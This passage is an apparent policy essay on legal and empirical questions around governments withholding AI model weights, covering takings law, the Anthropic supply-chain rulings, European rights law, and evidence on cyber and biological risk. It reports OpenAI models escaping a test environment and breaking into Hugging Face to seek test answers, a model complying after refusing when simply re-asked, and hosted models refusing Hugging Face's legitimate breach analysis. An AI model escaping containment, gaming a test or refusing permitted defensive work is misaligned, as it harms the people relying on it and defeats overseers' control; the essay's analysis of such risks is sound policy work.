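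The Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets can be property, but whether Monsanto had a claim depended on the law in force when it submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978 the statute guaranteed confidentiality, so disclosing or using data from those years could be a taking. Companies that submitted data after the 1978 change knew the new rules and had no such claim. Monsanto also had no claim for data from before 1972, when the statute did not guarantee confidentiality. Even where it had a claim, Monsanto could not block the disclosure and had to seek payment afterwards.

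A law that forced a developer to publish its weights, or hand them to a competitor, would give the developer a strong takings claim, especially if the developer had trained the model before the law existed. A requirement to submit future safety test results, with advance notice that the regulator would publish them, would be much less vulnerable to such a claim. *Monsanto* therefore gives legislators a reason to write disclosure rules early.

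An order to withhold weights leaves the secret intact, so a developer could rely less on *Monsanto*. The developer could still claim that the order had made the model nearly worthless. Courts judge such claims mainly by the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month halt to building near a lake was not automatically a taking. A hold of a few weeks would therefore rarely require payment, particularly if the developer could go on selling hosted access. Congress could choose to pay developers more than the Constitution requires, as it does for patent secrecy orders.

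### Limits on agency authority

An agency can restrict a release only if a statute gives it the power. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency makes a decision of great economic and political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that regulators would need new legislation to require approval for AI models. A court might decide a case on this ground to avoid ruling on whether model weights are speech.

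Since *Loper Bright* (2024), judges have had to interpret statutes for themselves instead of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear one. In a dispute over whether using a hosted model is an export, a judge would therefore not have to accept the Commerce Department's interpretation. Judges may still defer substantially to officials when national security is involved. The law that shields export decisions from ordinary review also makes it harder to bring such a dispute before a judge.

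A new statute would also have to address the speed of rulemaking. Mark and Scher warn that the usual procedure may be too slow for AI, so a threshold written into a rule could be out of date before it took effect. Congress could let a regulator change the threshold quickly, within limits set by the statute. Letting the regulator act without those limits would be faster still, but would weaken the clear standards that a licensing system needs.

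### Retaliation and the supply-chain rulings

A government may have the power to restrict a company and still act unlawfully if it uses that power to punish the company's speech. Two courts considered this in 2026, after the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The dispute began when the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but would not allow Claude to be used for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions.

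On 27 February President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth also barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even on work unrelated to the military. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes.

Anthropic won the first case, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), on 27 August, when the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it in violation of the First Amendment. The government's only written justification was a four-page memo, which officials produced after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. They had since backed away from the memo's main claim, that Anthropic could reach its models through a back door once the military had installed them. Their remaining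 justification was that they did not trust the company, largely because of its criticism in the press. The court also found it implausible that officials feared sabotage, because Hegseth had threatened to force the company to supply the same product and the Pentagon had kept negotiating for a contract.

The court also ruled that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the sanctions took effect, since the government had shown no urgency. It accepted that the Pentagon could buy AI from whomever it liked, but objected to the broader penalties.

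Anthropic lost the second case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), on 25 September. A panel of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other statute. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority held that weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's responsibility and that he had broken neither the statute nor the Constitution. Reason's article from that day, *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), attributes the designation to the company's refusal of contract terms, not to its speech.

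The rulings concern different statutes, so both can stand, but they are hard to reconcile on the officials' motives. The refusal and the criticism happened together, and a judge's view of the case depends heavily on which one seems to have caused the sanctions. The appeals ruling may not last. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to do so, because it has reversed decisions in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the panel for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading when Congress's own words supported a different one.

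Neither case was about releasing a model, and a government usually has more freedom to choose its suppliers than to stop a publication. But a developer could use the California reasoning against an order to withhold weights if officials had attacked its politics, treated similar models differently or justified the order only afterwards. Its case would be weaker if officials had published a threshold in advance and applied it to everyone. An urgent order against releasing open weights would also be easier to justify than the Pentagon's sanctions were, because a hearing after publication would come too late.

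Many disputes will never reach court, because a company that depends on officials' goodwill may keep quiet even if it would win. When the government took Fable 5 offline in June, Anthropic criticised the process but did not directly allege retaliation, as Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) observed. Londono's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (2026) argues that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits, which puts protected expression at risk.

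### European human-rights law

The European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 countries, allows restrictions more readily than the First Amendment does. Article 10 protects the freedom to receive and impart information and ideas, but lets states limit that freedom for listed purposes, including national security, public safety and the prevention of crime. Any limit must have a basis in law and be "necessary in a democratic society". In practice, it must meet a pressing need and be proportionate to it.

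The European Court of Human Rights does not forbid prior restraints as such, but it examines them with particular care. Its leading case arose from *Spycatcher*, a former intelligence officer's memoir that Margaret Thatcher's government tried to suppress. English courts had barred two newspapers from reporting his allegations. In 1991 the European Court narrowly accepted the ban for the period before the book came out in the United States in July 1987, but unanimously rejected it for the period afterwards because the information was no longer secret.

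By the same reasoning, a European state might justify briefly delaying the release of an unusually dangerous model's weights, but it would struggle to justify a ban once people could download that model or an equally capable one. A compulsory delay would also require rules that developers could find and understand, so an unpublished framework like the American one would be a poor legal basis for it.

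The parties could still dispute whether weights are information at all. The developer could cite *Autronic v. Switzerland* (1990), in which the European Court held that Article 10 covers the means of transmitting and receiving information as well as its content. If the court accepted this argument, the state would have to show how much danger the release added and why a milder measure would not be enough. American judges might never reach those questions if they decided that weights are merely a tool.

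## Whether withholding weights reduces harm

A government needs to know how much harm an order to withhold weights would prevent, whichever legal power it uses. That depends on the release's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of existing tools, and on how soon a rival publishes an equally capable model.

### Estimating marginal risk

*Open weights, open questions*, an article on the legal-technology site ComplexDiscovery, credits a December 2023 policy brief by Rishi Bommasani and other Stanford and Princeton researchers with making marginal risk central to the debate on open models. Estimating marginal risk takes five steps, illustrated here with a model that finds software flaws.

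1. Identify the threat precisely. "Cyberattacks" is too vague, but "criminals with little skill break into hospitals" is specific enough to test.
2. Find out what these criminals can already do with search engines, free hacking tools, older open models and hosted models whose safeguards they can get round.
3. Consider the existing defences, such as software updates, backups and network monitoring.
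4. Estimate the added danger, meaning the further attacks that would succeed because of the release, after allowing for the defenders' response.
5. State the uncertainty, including which assumptions would change the result.

Suppose a trial finds that 20 out of 100 amateurs can break into a copy of a hospital's network with existing tools, and 32 can with the new model. If monitoring would stop half of these break-ins, the release adds six successful attacks per 100 attempts. A trial this small could easily be off by several people. It also doesn't measure how many criminals would try. At six per 100, the release would add three successful attacks if 50 criminals tried and 3,000 if 50,000 did.

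### NTIA's decision to wait

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to study whether the government should restrict open weights. NTIA received 332 public comments, and its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) concluded that there was too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently.

NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from smaller models and other technology, and greater than the risk from weights that were already public. Very few risks met all three conditions in 2024. NTIA found that no model, open or closed, gave more help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons than the internet did. It thought the added danger from hacking was unclear because attackers could already get effective tools for free.

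NTIA recommended that the government collect evidence, track how quickly open models caught up with closed ones, and restrict access if the risks grew. This was reasonable for the models of 2024, but much of the evidence behind it is now out of date.

### The evidence on hacking

The best public tests of open models' hacking ability come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open models with older closed ones. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025.

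Safeguards hardly interfered with these tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open model, sometimes refused a task but complied when the testers asked again. At advertised prices, one long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model did not get as far. The simulated networks had no staff defending them, so the results do not show how the models would do against a well-defended company. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, also judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

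Open models then improved quickly. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Moonshot's model matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger security, though neither completed the hardest one. Moonshot's model reached this level even though the company had filtered its training data. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to selected organisations on 9 June, and Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November. Anthropic's restrictions therefore kept this level of ability from the general public for about five months.

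An open model can also make security updates dangerous. Firefox's developers publish the code that fixes a flaw before most users receive the update, and an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) had GLM-5.3 do this for six Firefox releases. It produced attacks that needed only one click from the victim, for roughly $1,000 per release. This was a controlled test, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) point out in *The Epoch Brief*, and a closed model or a skilled person might have managed the same. But it shows a specific threat, and delivering updates faster is a specific defence against it.

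Evidence from real attacks is harder to interpret. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues cited AI companies' own security analyses in reporting that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI tools in their operations. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Some attackers used cheap open models, while others bought illicitly resold access to AI models. Withholding weights would not have prevented the resale of access, and the attackers who used open models might have switched to buying it.

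In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) writes that AI's hacking risks began to materialise in October with a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws, which some people called "Black October". But more disclosures can also mean that defenders are finding more flaws, and Lambert thought the strain on security staff looked like a sign that the system was working. Nobody has yet published a good estimate of how many successful attacks would not have happened without open weights.

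The cumulative trend that Tse and colleagues want developers to review is already visible in hacking. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3, from July, beat GLM-5.2 at hacking but was still far behind the leading American models. By November, K3.1 Pro had reached the level of Mythos 5, which Anthropic had thought too dangerous to release without safeguards. Assessors could miss such a trend under NTIA's third condition, which compares each release only with weights that are already public. NTIA did warn that having one unsafe model in existence does not make it wise to publish another. Assessors could also compare each release with a fixed baseline, such as the best open model of a year earlier.

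### The evidence on biology

The evidence on biological weapons has also changed since 2024, though it is less direct. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. These test results are much weaker evidence than a finding that the models would help, but they are a clear change from NTIA's conclusion that models gave no more help than the internet.

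Some of this ability has reached open models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests by SaferAI, a nonprofit, in which GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology and hacking. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, which included biology questions with both peaceful and harmful uses.

As NTIA noted, someone who gets answers to such questions from a model still has to produce the pathogen, which takes equipment and laboratory skill. The tests therefore measure one part of the threat, and the rest depends on how far a model can replace practical experience. The case for withholding weights on biological grounds rests mainly on how many people one successful attack could kill, because there is little evidence of how likely such an attack is.

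### How far open models trail closed ones

If a comparable open model will soon be available, withholding weights can delay harm only briefly. Several groups have tried to measure how far open models lag behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached the best open model's score on a general index of AI ability. On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out.

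*Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, measures the general gap between open and closed models, and the group's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) measures the gap in hacking. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looks at how long a task models can complete, and an undated forum post, *How far behind are open models?*, combines 17 tests.

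| Estimate | Lag of open models | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | 93 days | The best open model's score on a general index, and when a public closed model reached it |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | 4 months | The average gap on a different general index since January |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | About 4.4 months | The length of task that models can complete |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | 6–7 months | GLM-5.3's score on an index of hacking ability, and when closed models stood at that level |
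| AISI, July 2026 | 4–7 months | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro against closed models on AISI's own hacking tests |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 4–6 or 8–10 months | Public tests (shorter lag) or private tests (longer lag) |

The estimates differ partly because open models have been catching up faster in some skills than in others. Lee and Barry also published theirs before Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro, so the gap in hacking may now be smaller. The difference between public and private tests is a reason for caution, because developers can train a model, deliberately or not, on material that resembles a public test. A general index may therefore make open models look closer to the best closed models than they are.

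None of these numbers directly measures how long a particular order would keep a dangerous ability from criminals. Raschka notes that companies may have had equally good private models earlier than the public record suggests. A downloadable model can also be hard to use. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for running Kimi K3, which is beyond most amateurs unless somebody else runs it for them. An official should therefore start with the measured lag and ask when a specific group could use a model with the ability in question.

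### Twelve months on paper, three in practice

Suppose a developer withholds a model's weights for twelve months, and a rival publishes an equally capable model after three. With either model, criminals would cause $50 million a month in extra damage. Withholding the weights would prevent $150 million in damage, because criminals could use the rival's model after the first three months. Without the rival's release, it would prevent $600 million over the year.

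If defenders use the three months to repair enough software to reduce the damage by a fifth, they prevent another $90 million in damage over the remaining nine months, bringing the total benefit to $240 million.

Suppose that honest users would have gained $30 million a month from the weights, so they lose $90 million in the first three months. After that, most of them can use the rival's model, but some cannot, perhaps because their employers forbid Chinese models, and those users lose $5 million a month in total. If the developer releases the weights when the rival publishes, the net gain from withholding them is $150 million. If it withholds them for the full year, the net gain falls to $105 million, because the last nine months cost users $45 million and prevent no harm.

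These figures are invented, and smaller benefits from the hold would reverse the result. If criminals would cause only $20 million a month in extra damage and defenders did nothing with the time, a three-month hold would prevent $60 million in damage and cost $90 million. The calculation also counts the damage in those three months as prevented, when it may only be postponed. If hospitals repair their software only after criminals start attacking, the same attacks may happen three months later.

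The developer usually cannot know when a rival will publish. But given the lags measured in 2026, withholding weights for a full year would probably stop being useful before the year ended. The developer should review the decision whenever somebody publishes a comparable model, and check that the two models are equal in the dangerous skill.

### A model of who withholding delays

The example treats all attackers alike, although a foreign intelligence service can get a substitute for a withheld model much more easily than an amateur can. Commey built a mathematical model of this difference with three groups: sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals; opportunistic attackers, who attack only when it is easy; and defenders spread across many organisations. The developer can keep access controlled, give selected defenders the AI model before publishing the weights, publish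 the weights immediately with safeguards, or publish them with minimal restrictions.

Under controlled access, sophisticated adversaries and defenders both look for substitutes. They may train their own model, find a foreign one or buy access through an intermediary, and adversaries may also steal the weights. Commey assumes that a group's chance of finding a substitute in the next month does not depend on how long it has already been looking. If the rate is λ per year, the probability that the group has a substitute after t years is

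1 − e^(−λt).

In Commey's baseline, λ is 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. After one year, the chance of having a substitute is therefore 61% for the adversaries and 50% for the defenders. Publishing the weights would raise both to 100%, which adds 39 percentage points for the adversaries and 50 for the defenders. If the model is equally useful to both, publication helps the defenders more. More generally, controlled access gives sophisticated adversaries an advantage whenever they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

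That does not make publication the better choice, because opportunistic attackers have hardly any substitutes and gain almost all of the ability at once. The model also includes the benefits of access, the time honest users lose to safeguards, and the losses that follow because nobody can recall the weights.

Giving defenders the model first works only if they put protection in place before the adversaries find a substitute and before the weights become public. If defenders do so at a rate of μ per year and have exclusive access for τ years, the probability of success is

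μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where λ is the adversaries' rate. Commey's baseline for μ is 2.5, which means that defenders need almost five months on average. A head start of 30 days then succeeds 18% of the time, one of three months 42%, and one of a year 70%. If defenders needed only two weeks on average, 30 days would succeed about 86% of the time. A short hold therefore depends far more on how fast defenders work than on a few extra weeks. Project Glasswing is a discouraging precedent in this respect, because maintainers had fixed only a small share of the reported flaws months after it began.

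Commey compared the four policies at the baseline and then at 2,048 other combinations of assumptions. A higher welfare score is better.

| Policy | Welfare score at the baseline | Share of combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Selected defenders first, then open weights | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Open weights at once, with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
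| Open weights at once, minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

At the baseline, the best head start for defenders is 1.72 years, but Commey warns against treating this as a recommendation because it is close to the model's two-year maximum. The percentages depend on the ranges of values Commey chose to try, so they are not probabilities. With narrower or wider ranges, controlled access is best in anywhere from 7.7% to 32.3% of the combinations.

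The ranking depends partly on how much opportunistic misuse there is. Controlled access is best in 2.5% of the combinations with the least, but in 38.2% of those with the most. It also does better when adversaries are slow to find substitutes and when openness has few other benefits. If defenders find substitutes much faster than adversaries do, publication mainly helps the adversaries. In one of Commey's examples, publication adds 3.7 times as much to adversaries' ability as to defenders'. Safeguards that skilled attackers can remove may still be worthwhile, because they stop some casual misusers.

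Commey's argument that controlled access can delay defenders more than adversaries is convincing where adversaries have private routes to a substitute, such as theft. It is weaker for the route that matters most in the lag figures, a rival publishing its own weights. Both groups then get the substitute on the same day, whereas Commey assumes they find substitutes independently. No one has yet measured the rates for either group, so an official can't use Commey's model to decide whether to approve a particular release. But it is useful for deciding what to measure, starting with how long defenders take to turn access into working protection.

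### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, defenders needed an open model to respond to a real attack. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with their safeguards reduced when the models escaped the test environment through an unknown flaw and reached the internet. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, to look for the test's answers, according to ComplexDiscovery. OpenAI later found that an internal research model was mainly responsible, according to Commey's summary of its investigation.

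Hugging Face had to work out what the intruder had done from more than 17,000 recorded events. Its staff first tried closed models from commercial providers, which refused to analyse the material because it contained real attack commands. They then finished the analysis by running GLM-5.2 on their own computers, which also kept details of the breach from any outside company.

This is good evidence that safeguards on hosted models can obstruct defenders in an emergency, but it does not show how often that happens or how much longer the work would have taken without GLM-5.2. As alternatives, Commey suggests that providers could give approved emergency teams a mode with fewer refusals, or that defenders could keep a tested model on their own machines without anyone publishing its weights. These would suit a large hospital group or a national response team, but a small company is unlikely to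 have arranged either before an attack.

The breach is also a reason not to rely on withholding weights. OpenAI had not published the model that was mainly responsible, but the harm occurred anyway because the company failed to contain the model. An order to keep such a model private would not have changed who ran the test.

### The open-weights letter and Amodei's reply

Nvidia's industry letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July, opposes broad limits on open models. Its 25 original signatories included Hugging Face, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Mozilla. OpenAI and Google soon added their names, and Amazon appears in a later list published by Microsoft.

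The signatories argued that open weights let universities and small companies build on advanced models without training their own, create competition, and let customers avoid depending on one provider. They admitted that nobody can control weights after release or easily trace altered versions. But they opposed a ban because defenders need models as capable as the attackers', outsiders can find and repair weaknesses in a model they can examine, and relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions" and to help researchers and startups get computing power.

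Many signatories would profit from this policy. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observed that Nvidia gains from every additional model that creates demand for its chips. Meta and Mistral have published open models of their own. These financial interests do not refute the letter, but its claims about security need independent evidence.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied on 27 July. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights, and he called open models without dangerous abilities "a public good". He accepted the arguments about access, competition and customer control. He also said that banning American companies from using Chinese open models would not stop criminals from using them. His greatest fear, he said, was an authoritarian government with a powerful model, whether or not it published the weights.

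Amodei proposed three measures: keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, stopping large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Anthropic has commercial interests in these measures too, particularly in stopping distillation.

He disagreed with the letter mainly about whether openness helps defenders more than attackers. His example was biology, where a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. If he is right, a three-month hold would postpone an attack but leave almost no time to build a defence. In software, three months is enough to repair many flaws, so hacking and pandemics call for different rules.

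The two sides are closer than their public argument suggested. Neither wants a general ban, and the signatories support testing models. But Amodei wants testing to be mandatory before release, which would matter only if a model that did badly faced some consequence. If officials could block its release, some open models would remain unpublished even without a general ban. He also admits that testing would have to be global, including in China, to be effective.

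### Competition and dependence on foreign models

Withholding weights also affects prices and who controls the technology. Two days before the industry letter, nearly 200 startups asked the Trump administration not to cut off Chinese open models. According to ComplexDiscovery, they argued that a ban would raise their costs and strengthen a few large American providers. Mozilla, which signed the industry letter, calculated that on 1 September the best open model was three points behind the leading closed one on a general index and cost 60% as much. If open models disappeared, customers would lose some of that saving and closed providers would have less reason to cut prices.

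Companies that sell hosted access profit from keeping weights secret, but Commey points out that publishing weights can serve private interests too. It can weaken a competitor's product or win users for the publisher's other services, while misuse harms other people. A company's preference for either policy is therefore not good evidence of what the public needs.

Countries without a leading AI developer worry mainly about control, since a foreign government can cut off access to a hosted model, as the June directive did. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language, and a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model and released its weights, data and code. These are good examples of independence, but a rule that applied only to models with dangerous abilities would probably not affect them.

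Independence is harder to achieve with the most capable models. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, which leaves about 18% for everyone else. A country with few chips may have to rent foreign computers to run a large open model. It would still be better off than with a closed model, because it could move the weights to another provider if the first cut it off.

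Withholding American weights would not necessarily make other countries depend on hosted American models, because they could choose Chinese open ones. In December, Raschka found that the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the best closed models, almost twice as far behind as the Chinese model K3.1 Pro. Commey notes that China also promotes open models abroad, especially in poorer countries. A country can keep a Chinese model it has downloaded, but it still depends on a Chinese company to publish the next one.
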